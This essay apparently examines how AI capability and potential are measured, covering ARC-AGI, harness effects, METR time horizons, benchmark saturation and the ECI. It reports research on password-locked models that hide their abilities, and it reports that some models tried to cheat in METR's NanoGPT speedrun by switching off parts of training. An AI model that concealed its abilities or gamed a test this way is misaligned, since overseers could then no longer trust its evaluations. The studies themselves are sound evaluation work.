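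### The triviality problem

If we drop all the limits, every general-purpose computer has the same potential. For any computable ability, such as playing chess or translating Welsh, there is a program that has it, and a teacher could send that program to any of these computers.

This argument may also apply to people. Hernández-Orallo points out that humans are, in a way, universal Turing machines, since someone with a pencil and enough paper can follow any program by hand. That person could play chess as well as the best software does. But if the software performs a hundred billion operations per move and the person takes ten seconds per operation, the first move will take about 30,000 years.

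Limits on memory and time make some differences reappear. For example, a home computer with 64 kilobytes of memory cannot hold a neural network with seven billion adjustable numbers, because at one byte each they would fill its memory more than 100,000 times over. We can calculate this limit without running an experiment.

When two systems both have plenty of memory, limits on the teacher matter more. Both systems succeed if the lesson is the finished program, and both almost certainly fail if it is random coin tosses, since the chance that the first 1,000 tosses match a particular 1,000-bit program is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. Good learners do better than bad ones only when the lesson leaves something they can work out, as a textbook or a set of practice problems does, so a measure of potential has to account for how much the teacher contributed.

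### Which changes leave the same system

A similar problem affects capability, which should be simpler because it concerns only what a system can do now. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start by defining the model. They identify a language model with the function at its core, which takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token in its vocabulary a score that helps determine what comes next. On this definition, the model is its architecture and its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They treat the prompt, any filters, the software that splits text into tokens and the rule for picking the next token as conditions of the test.

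On this view, a model with a better prompt is the same model in better conditions, like a person reading in better light, but retraining its parameters makes it a different model. Taken literally, that would mean no neural network could realise its potential through training, because training would always replace it. Yet we say that a child who learns to read is still the same child, even though learning changes the child's brain.

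Harding and Sharadin say that where a model ends is largely a matter of convention, and they suggest counting as part of the model whatever stays fixed across all its evaluations. They also think that once the software around a model becomes complicated enough, for example by chaining many calls to it, it is appropriate to speak of a new model.

To define a system's potential, the part that stays fixed has to include some means of change. For example, the system could be the starting network together with its training procedure, so that retraining is something the system does. How much potential a system has will depend on what the tester counts as part of it, but I doubt this does much harm if the tester states that choice openly. We can check the claim "This network could translate Welsh after a month of training on Welsh books" whether or not we call the result the same network.

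A tester still has to decide how much of a success to credit to the system. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks it for 23 + 34. The model's answer is right only by coincidence. In another, a man named Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has already seen every vase with its label. Kevin is perfectly reliable on this test, yet his result is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

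They think most researchers implicitly use a looser standard, by which a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably in some set of conditions. Unless those conditions are restricted, too much counts as a capability. A prompt containing all the answers to a test would let almost any recent model pass it, just as the right program would let any computer play chess.

### Testing children before and after teaching

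Psychologists faced the same questions about help long before language models existed. In the 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two children who both solved problems at the level of an average eight-year-old when working alone, so an ordinary test would give them the same score. With hints from an adult, one solved problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other solved only those meant for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and with help the zone of proximal development. He thought it showed which abilities were about to mature.

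Dynamic testing applies this idea by testing people, teaching them, then testing them again. Reuven Feuerstein, who worked with immigrant children in Israel, let his testers intervene freely by explaining, encouraging, or trying something else if the first approach failed. In the United States, Milton Budoff used more standardized coaching, often on a puzzle in which children copy patterns with coloured blocks. He then sorted the children into those who had done well from the start, those who gained from the coaching, and those who did not.

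Feuerstein's approach gives each child the best chance to improve, but a large gain may be due to an excellent tester, which makes children hard to compare. Budoff's approach makes comparison easier but may miss a child who would have responded to a different lesson. Neither approach can find the upper limit of what a child could learn, because a child who improves might have improved further, and one who doesn't might have done so with another lesson.

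Gains are also harder to measure than scores. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what the two tests have in common but keeps the errors in both. If the tests are equally reliable and their scores are equally spread out, the reliability of the gain is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each test and c is the correlation between them. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.8, the gain has a reliability of only 0.5, so half of the differences between children's gains are noise. Many testers therefore use the score after teaching, or count how many hints the child needed.

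If dynamic tests reveal potential, they should predict later achievement better than ordinary tests do. Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies of how well dynamic tests predict achievement, 15 of which gave correlations they could analyse, and found that the advantage depended on the circumstances. Dynamic tests predicted better when the feedback was the same whatever the child answered, and when the pupils had disabilities. They also predicted results on other dynamic tests, or on tests of specific skills, better than they predicted teachers' judgements or results on tests that rank pupils against each other.

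This is limited support for Vygotsky. A dynamic test might predict another dynamic test partly because the two have the same format. And for a child with ordinary schooling, a conventional test already reflects years of teaching, so ten more minutes of it may not add much information. The extra information should be most valuable for children whose past opportunities were poor or very unequal, the children Feuerstein wanted to help.

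### Intelligence as efficient learning

Opportunities are far more unequal among machines than among people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is evidence of intelligence in people only because we know roughly how they acquired it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also have helped her learn other things. Developers may have built a chess program's knowledge into it. With unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, Chollet says, they can give a program as much skill as they like.

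His definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skills, takes both into account. A system's priors are what it knows at the start, and its experience is what it meets while learning. Roughly, a system gets more credit for mastering a task that differs greatly from what it has already met, and less if it needed a lot of priors or experience to do so. If two programs reach the same standard at a game, one after ten practice rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge.

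This largely deals with the triviality problem. A computer that receives a finished chess program has been given everything it needed, so it deserves almost no credit for playing well. But the formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, as universal intelligence does, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Efficiency is also different from potential. A girl might learn her first hundred words of French much faster than her brother and then stop at a thousand, while he carries on.

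Chollet also created a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape can be symmetrical. He intended this restriction to make comparisons between people and machines fairer.

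Controlling for experience proved harder. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a check of Google's Gemini 3 on the second version of the test. The prompt contained grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. The foundation concludes that the model had probably seen a great deal of ARC data. Developers can also have a model generate millions of puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful ones.

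*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the foundation's yearly competition on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. That is a large improvement in skill at these puzzles, but we would have to know how much practice each system had to work out the improvement in Chollet's kind of intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning more directly. It has 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In effect it is a dynamic test in which the player learns by playing.

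The score for each level a system completes is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took, and h is the number taken by a middle-ranking player among the people who finished that level. Thinking is free. Beating the human number earns a small bonus, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

The formula combines how far a system gets with how efficiently it gets there, which can produce strange results. A system that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as people take scores 25%, while one that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. For someone interested in potential, the first result is surely more impressive.

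Each level also limits systems to five times the number of actions people need. The foundation points out that this hardly affects scores, because a success that slow would score at most 4%. The limit matters more for anyone trying to find the most a system can do, because a system that needs six times as many actions as people gets the same zero as one that would never finish.

The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games depends on how it selected them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it only if at least two of them finished every level. Every game can therefore be solved by some untrained people, but a typical person may well fail many of them. The paper reports 2,893 attempts by 486 people, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which accompanies the published data, gives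 458 participants.

When the test came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best AI score, 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the foundation's standard conditions, and by December Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2% under the same conditions, according to Faisal. Because these scores come from different models, they show how quickly developers can produce better systems. That is a kind of potential, but it belongs to the developers and their methods as much as to any particular network.

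### One model under different conditions

To find out what a particular model can do, a tester has to put some effort into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing budget or further training to bring out its abilities. In an early example that Harding and Sharadin mention, Mirchandani and colleagues significantly improved language models' results on Chollet's original puzzles just by changing how the software split the puzzles into tokens.

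Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each new grid and passes its chosen action back to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed the record when it grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

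OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to all users. He accepted that companies might use different settings, as long as they reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The testers varied how much reasoning the model did as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs:

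| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Under the standard harness, each increase in effort raised the score, by 16.2 points, then 4.5, then 3.4. Better memory raised the score to over 98%, even with medium effort, as the second column shows. Someone who saw only the standard harness scores might reasonably have guessed that the model was approaching a ceiling below 70%, and would have badly underestimated it.

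The second column is flat for a different reason. A score of 99.9% is nearly the highest possible, so the test limits any further increase. These scores establish a lower limit on the model's capability, but they don't show whether it would have gone on to master much harder games.

More reasoning made the whole test cheaper. ARC Prize explains that the model needed fewer actions when it reasoned more, so the testers had to call it fewer times. Comparing at equal effort per move is therefore different from comparing at equal total cost, and neither is obviously fairer.

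In the December results, the size of the leading model's advantage depended on whether the models used the standard harness or provider adapters. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, a gap of 20.5 points. With provider adapters, they scored 100% and 97.5%, a gap of 2.5 points. The smaller gap may be misleading, because two models near the top of a test have little room to differ.

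### When the help contains the answer

Part of a model's score can also come from its harness. Before the release of ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One from Duke University let the model run its own code on the record of its past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

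The first result proves that a system can score zero and still have considerable ability. The second is much weaker evidence of inability, because a different harness might have worked. The foundation is also right to ask whose intelligence a tailor-made harness measures. To illustrate this, it released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players, which is similar to what Kevin did with his memorised vases.

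There is some disagreement about what the games measure. The foundation takes the 97.1% as clear evidence that trouble perceiving the grids does not hold models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), however, argues that perception, rather than planning, determines results on the test. The foundation's inference seems too quick, since a model that can run code on past grids may be using the code to make up for poor perception. If perception is the main obstacle, a low score is weaker evidence that a model is slow to learn, because a person who could not see the games clearly would also use too many moves.

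The standard harness and the provider adapter give more reliable evidence of a model's ability than the Duke harness, because neither contains strategies for these games. The higher of their two scores is usually the better guide to capability, but a customer who will use the model without the adapter has reason to look at the lower one.

### Further training and hidden ability

Training can bring out abilities that prompts and tools miss, but it can also create new ones. If a model fails a test but passes after a month of training on similar problems, it may have had the ability all along or just acquired it. The amount of training needed is a clue. If a handful of examples is enough, it makes sense to say that the model could already do the task, just as a driver who needs ten minutes to get used to a hired car already knows how to drive.

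In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues tested this kind of elicitation on models whose hidden abilities they knew. They trained language models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the full ability without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough, and training on one task could restore abilities locked with a different password. When they had no demonstrations but could score the model's answers, rewarding good answers still often worked.

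The model's score with the password gives testers a target, so they can see how far short of it an elicitation method falls. Testers have no such target for an ordinary model. If ten methods all yield scores of 60%, they may have reached the model's limit, or they may share a weakness, as the four effort settings did under ARC Prize's standard harness.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that training may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who would have to write the demonstrations. Similarly, a mathematics teacher can use last year's problems to check whether a pupil has reached the standard of last year's class. But if the pupil could go on to prove theorems that the teacher cannot follow, the teacher will have trouble choosing a lesson that develops this ability, and may not recognise a proof when the pupil produces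 one.

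## What benchmarks show when systems outgrow them

When an AI system passes some of a benchmark's tasks and fails others, the results set both a lower and an upper limit on estimates of its capability, at least for that kind of task and under the conditions of the test. Once the system passes nearly all the tasks, only the lower limit remains, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. Two systems can then differ greatly in capability and still score about the same, just as a good school athlete and an Olympic champion would tie if a high-jump bar stopped at 1.5 metres.

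### An exam with a ceiling

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions written by experts from over 100 fields. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a paper of the same name and reported a best score of 8%. By October 2025, the leading systems scored about 25%, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic figures in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

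A score of 8% showed a lot about what the models of early 2025 could not do. Anyone who claimed that they matched experts in all these fields had to explain why they failed more than nine questions in ten. Fable 5.2 still fails about a quarter, so the exam isn't saturated yet. But the best score rose by 66 points in less than two years, perhaps partly because of the tools, and later models can add at most 26 more, however much better they are.

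The remaining failures are also harder to interpret. Some questions will be very hard, while others may have a wrong answer in the key. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, points out that faulty tasks could cap every model's score at 98%. Nobody could then use the benchmark to find out which tasks a model completes 99% of the time.

Near the top of a benchmark's scale, even the size of an improvement depends on whether one counts points gained or errors removed. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions. (Their starting figure for Humanity's Last Exam is a little below Phan's.) The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is twice as large in percentage points, but the error rate fell by only 21% there, compared with 40% on GPQA Diamond.

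Benchmarks are short-lived partly by design. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. A benchmark of tasks that no model could do for twenty years would last longer, but every model would score zero until then.

### Measuring difficulty in working hours

METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale by timing people on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. GPT-4 managed 4-minute tasks in 2023, and o1 managed 40-minute tasks at the end of 2024. Few single exams would have given useful scores to all three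 models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to complete each task as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the geometric mean is 4 hours and the ordinary average is 5. People's times vary so much that ordinary averages would make METR's estimates about 25% longer.

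The model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. Staff check for attempts that earned the points by a trick. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that in this case falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. It can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time people need, h is the time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, whatever b is. For a model with h = 2 hours and b = 1, the curve gives an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore only half an hour.

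A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and a model that succeeds at them usually finishes several times faster. The people METR times come to each task with little background, like a new hire, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of what an experienced employee does in two hours. Success rates also vary widely around the 50% figure, even among tasks of similar length. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

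A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A METR researcher estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The method may not work at all for some collections of tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid programming jobs, and the price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Yet OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success, and the METR researcher doesn't know why.

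### Running out of failures

The 95% intervals around METR's estimates show saturation beginning. The first four rows below are from METR's revised estimates of early 2026, and the last is from Lee.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
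| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5 to 66 | 5.5 |

The lower limit stays at roughly half the estimate for every model in the table, because every model passed plenty of tasks. The upper limit depends on failures at long tasks, and by Claude Opus 4.6 there were too few failures to estimate it precisely.

The logistic curve shows why a few failures matter so much. Suppose the ten longest tasks in a test each take 16 hours and b is 1. A model with a horizon of 200 hours would pass 9.3 of them on average, and one with a horizon of 2,000 hours would pass 9.9, so a single faulty task could hide a tenfold difference in horizon.

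METR anticipated this and enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new suite, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the new suite. Lee concludes that it was clearly better than earlier models, but that nobody could say how much better, or whether progress had really sped up. The benchmark could still be used to rank systems after it had largely stopped being useful for measuring the gaps between them, because models tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, which makes a comparison between two models somewhat more precise than the horizon estimate for either.

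In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon results and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the model as completing some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. The model's true horizon may have been well above that, but the suite had very few longer tasks to test it on.

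Enlarging the suite also changed earlier estimates. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time for models released since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR also moved to different testing software, but attributes only a small part of the changes to that. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, which means the enlarged suite measures a slightly different quantity. Anyone who extends a scale by adding harder tasks faces this problem, and it will be worse when the old and new tasks have less in common.

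### The extension of November 2026

Earlier in the year, a METR staff member wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks that could measure the best models' horizons until the end of 2026. METR published its attempt on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones.

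On tasks that a program can score, the length of the work AI models can finish has continued to grow exponentially. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the leading models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. METR first reported a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little more than threefold per year.

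The evidence for the new part of the scale is weaker than for the old part, because most of the human times are estimates. Even before the extension, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons much more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the earlier results while allowing for this uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28 to 47%.

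The doubling time holds up because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount cancels out. If METR's times were all twice too long, horizons of 2, 4 and 8 hours would really be 1, 2 and 4, and the horizon would still double at each step. But an error that grows with the length of the task doesn't cancel. If METR overestimates only the long tasks, or gives the harder ones to stronger people, growth will look faster or slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test the second possibility without more data from METR. The doubling time of 3.6 months is therefore more trustworthy than a horizon of one week, but neither is as secure at this length as it was when most tasks took minutes. (Whether an hour means the same amount of ability at every length is a separate question.)

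### Tasks that need judgement

Results were weaker on the new open-ended tasks. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, METR rated the best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

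METR had begun to rely on a few such tasks before the November update. It used only five when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September (METR, 2026), and one was a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated. Five tasks can reveal a good deal about one model but are too few to plot a growth curve. Faisal notes that the small number of judgement tasks in the update makes it hard to predict how fast models will improve at them.

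These results partly support Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased. The objection to the sample seems overstated for the trend, since the doubling time changed little in ErnestScribbler's analysis. The objection to the tasks is stronger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that take people two to four hours. On a METR-style curve, that would be a horizon of a few hours at most, rather than a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

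Still, a test can accurately measure performance on the tasks it contains even if its results don't hold for ordinary office work. The November results rule out treating one horizon as a measure of everything a model can do. A model might be able to finish a week of well-specified programming but be unable to choose a research programme worth a week's work.

Judgement tasks also have a ceiling of their own. Scores would stop rising once a model's designs were better than METR's staff could appreciate.

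### What longer tasks would cost

METR could remove much of the doubt about long tasks by timing more people on them. Suppose it wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each and two human attempts at every task. That would take

50 × 32 × 2 = 3,200 hours

of expert work. At $150 an hour, the rate METR has assumed elsewhere for AI researchers, the bill would be $480,000. Nobody would have designed a task, written the scoring program or run a model for that money. Because METR uses only successful attempts, it would also have to pay for more than two attempts at any task that somebody failed.

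The larger difficulty is that the amount of expert work grows with the horizon. If horizons rise tenfold in a year, the same plan will require 320-hour tasks and 32,000 hours of expert work a year later. One person would need about 16 years to do that work full-time, though many people could share it.

Sharing the work doesn't shorten a single long task, because METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. At 167 working hours a month, a 600-hour task takes a person 3.6 months, and on the current trend, the time horizon of the best models will double while that person is working. Estimating the time instead is much quicker, but the method was attractive because somebody had done the work and been timed.

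Time horizons are also harder to define for very long tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a person on a three-year project talks to colleagues, gets feedback from a manager and may change the aim halfway through. The METR researcher asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do the project with the same feedback or alone. METR's suite had no tasks that involved interacting with a person, so its results could not answer this question.

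### Improving a record

A benchmark can also avoid a ceiling by asking for an improvement to something instead of a correct answer, because the best result so far can always become the record to beat. METR has tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. In about two years, the volunteers cut the time on standard hardware from 45 minutes to less than two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

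The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, a measure METR built on this contest. It is the budget at which a person and an AI system would achieve the same improvement. AI systems tend to find cheap improvements quickly and then fall behind, so they are better value than a person only below that budget.

METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs, and started them from a record set in March 2026. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Spending $3,300 on human labor would buy an improvement of about 1.3%.

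The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. Some models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish. The real gains are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort that METR estimates went into the contest. But stronger models have come out since, and the experiment covers only AI systems working alone.

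Unlike a pass-or-fail task, this test gives partial credit, and a much better system could score far above anything seen so far. There must be some fastest possible time, but nobody knows what it is. However, the test changes as people get better at it. A one per cent improvement saves 27 seconds when the time is 45 minutes but only 1.2 seconds when it is two minutes, and the second saving may be much harder to find. If the $2,500 figure is an average over the whole contest, it probably understates what a person would need to spend on the latest record, which makes the models look worse than they are.

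Comparing models from different years is awkward for a similar reason. If each model starts from the latest record when it is tested, the newer one faces a harder problem. If both start from the record of March 2026, the newer model's training data may include later improvements. METR can't prevent this by keeping the task secret, as it could with a private task, because the contest is public and its whole history is online.

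### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved mathematical problems remove another human limit, because nobody has to know the answer in advance. Experts could answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam when they wrote them, and METR needs people who can finish a task or at least estimate how long it would take. A computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no person could have found it, so a system that solves an open problem can show that it has gone beyond what people have managed so far.

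Some projects already test AI systems on open problems. FrontierMath, a benchmark of mathematical problems that mostly take experts hours or days, also includes a set that nobody has solved. First Proof collects open problems from mathematics and poses them to AI systems.

Solving an open problem is stronger evidence of a minimum level of capability than any exam score, because the system could not have already seen the answer. But the number of solutions is a poor measure of capability, since it also depends on which problems laboratories try and how much computing time they use. The time a problem has stayed open is not a good guide to its difficulty, since hundreds of people may have worked on a famous problem for decades, while an equally old one may have had only a few serious attempts.

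We learn even less from a model's failure on an open problem than from its failure on an ordinary benchmark. If a model fails a 16-hour task, we at least know that a person can do the task in 16 hours. The proof of an open problem may be slightly beyond the model's reach, far beyond it, or nonexistent. So unsolved problems can't provide the upper limit on a model's ability that benchmarks no longer provide once they are saturated.

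A list of open problems can also run out. Mathematicians will keep posing new ones, but the problems they pose after seeing what AI can do will be a different test from those on the old list.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by giving several models the same batch of open problems on the same day, with the same budget. If one model solved three problems and another solved two others, researchers would still have to decide how much each problem should count before calling either model better. They also could not reuse the test on next year's models, whose training data might include the solutions.

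## Whether the scores have equal units

Lewis argues that AI scores can rank models but cannot show that one model is twice as capable as another, or that progress is speeding up. One extra point may represent a small improvement on one part of a scale and a large one on another. The Archimedean theorem lets us space any finite list of systems evenly, so it doesn't settle whether the units are equal. We still need a reason to think the even spacing reflects something about the systems.

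### Hours of human work as a unit

Equal differences in METR's time horizons don't seem to be equal differences in capability, although the horizons look like the best candidate for a real unit because an hour is always the same length. After METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, the 50% horizons were 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The 426-minute increase is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. If every minute of horizon were an equal amount of capability, this one release would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

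Lewis points out that this always happens with exponential growth. If horizons double every six months, the latest seven months add more than all of earlier history. Changing minutes to hours or moving the zero point doesn't change this, because the steps keep their relative sizes. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The comparison also depends on the chosen success rate, since on the 80% horizon the step to Opus 4.6 was only 40% as large as everything before it.

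If we count doublings of task length instead, Opus 4.6 is 1.3 doublings ahead of Opus 4.5, which is about 9 doublings ahead of GPT-3.5 and its 30-second tasks. The step to Opus 4.6, which was larger than all earlier progress when measured in hours, is then about a seventh of the progress from GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.5.

Lewis prefers doublings because the time people need seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. He would need weeks with the textbooks to answer an exam question that a mathematics PhD student could do quickly, but few people would conclude that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Psychologists who study response times also find that a difference in ability tends to multiply the time by some factor. The exponential curve may therefore partly reflect how human completion times grow with difficulty. The length of a task also depends on who does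 it. On tasks taken from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired to do them.

An employer who pays by the hour might still prefer to count hours, because work that takes twice as long costs twice as much. Hours are a sensible measure of the work's value, but completing a task twice as long doesn't make a system twice as intelligent.

### An index built from many benchmarks

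The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method, which is close to item response theory. Psychologists developed that theory to compare students who had taken different exams. The index assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and so estimated all the capabilities and difficulties together. Two models can then have comparable numbers even if they never took the same test.

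To see where the units come from, suppose a benchmark has α = 1 and D = 0, and three models score 27%, 50% and 88%. Turning the equation round gives C = ln(score / (1 − score)), so their capabilities are about −1, 0 and 2. The second gap is twice the first. But the scores didn't establish that ratio. It comes from the logistic curve, and other curves give different ratios:

| Change in score | Logistic curve | Curve based on the normal distribution | Straight line |
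|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The curves roughly agree in the middle but differ enormously near the top, where the leading models tend to be on older benchmarks.

Data can sometimes settle which curve is right. Chess ratings once used the normal distribution, but the logistic curve replaced it because weak players beat strong ones more often than the normal curve predicted. AI scores near 0% and 100% are too noisy to settle the question this way. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with its ends cut off, and it fitted about as well as the logistic curve (R² values of 0.868 and 0.864). He thinks the choice makes little difference to the overall shape of the trend. But replacing the index with plain ranks also makes little difference (the two have a correlation of about 0.97), even though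 ranks don't have equal units.

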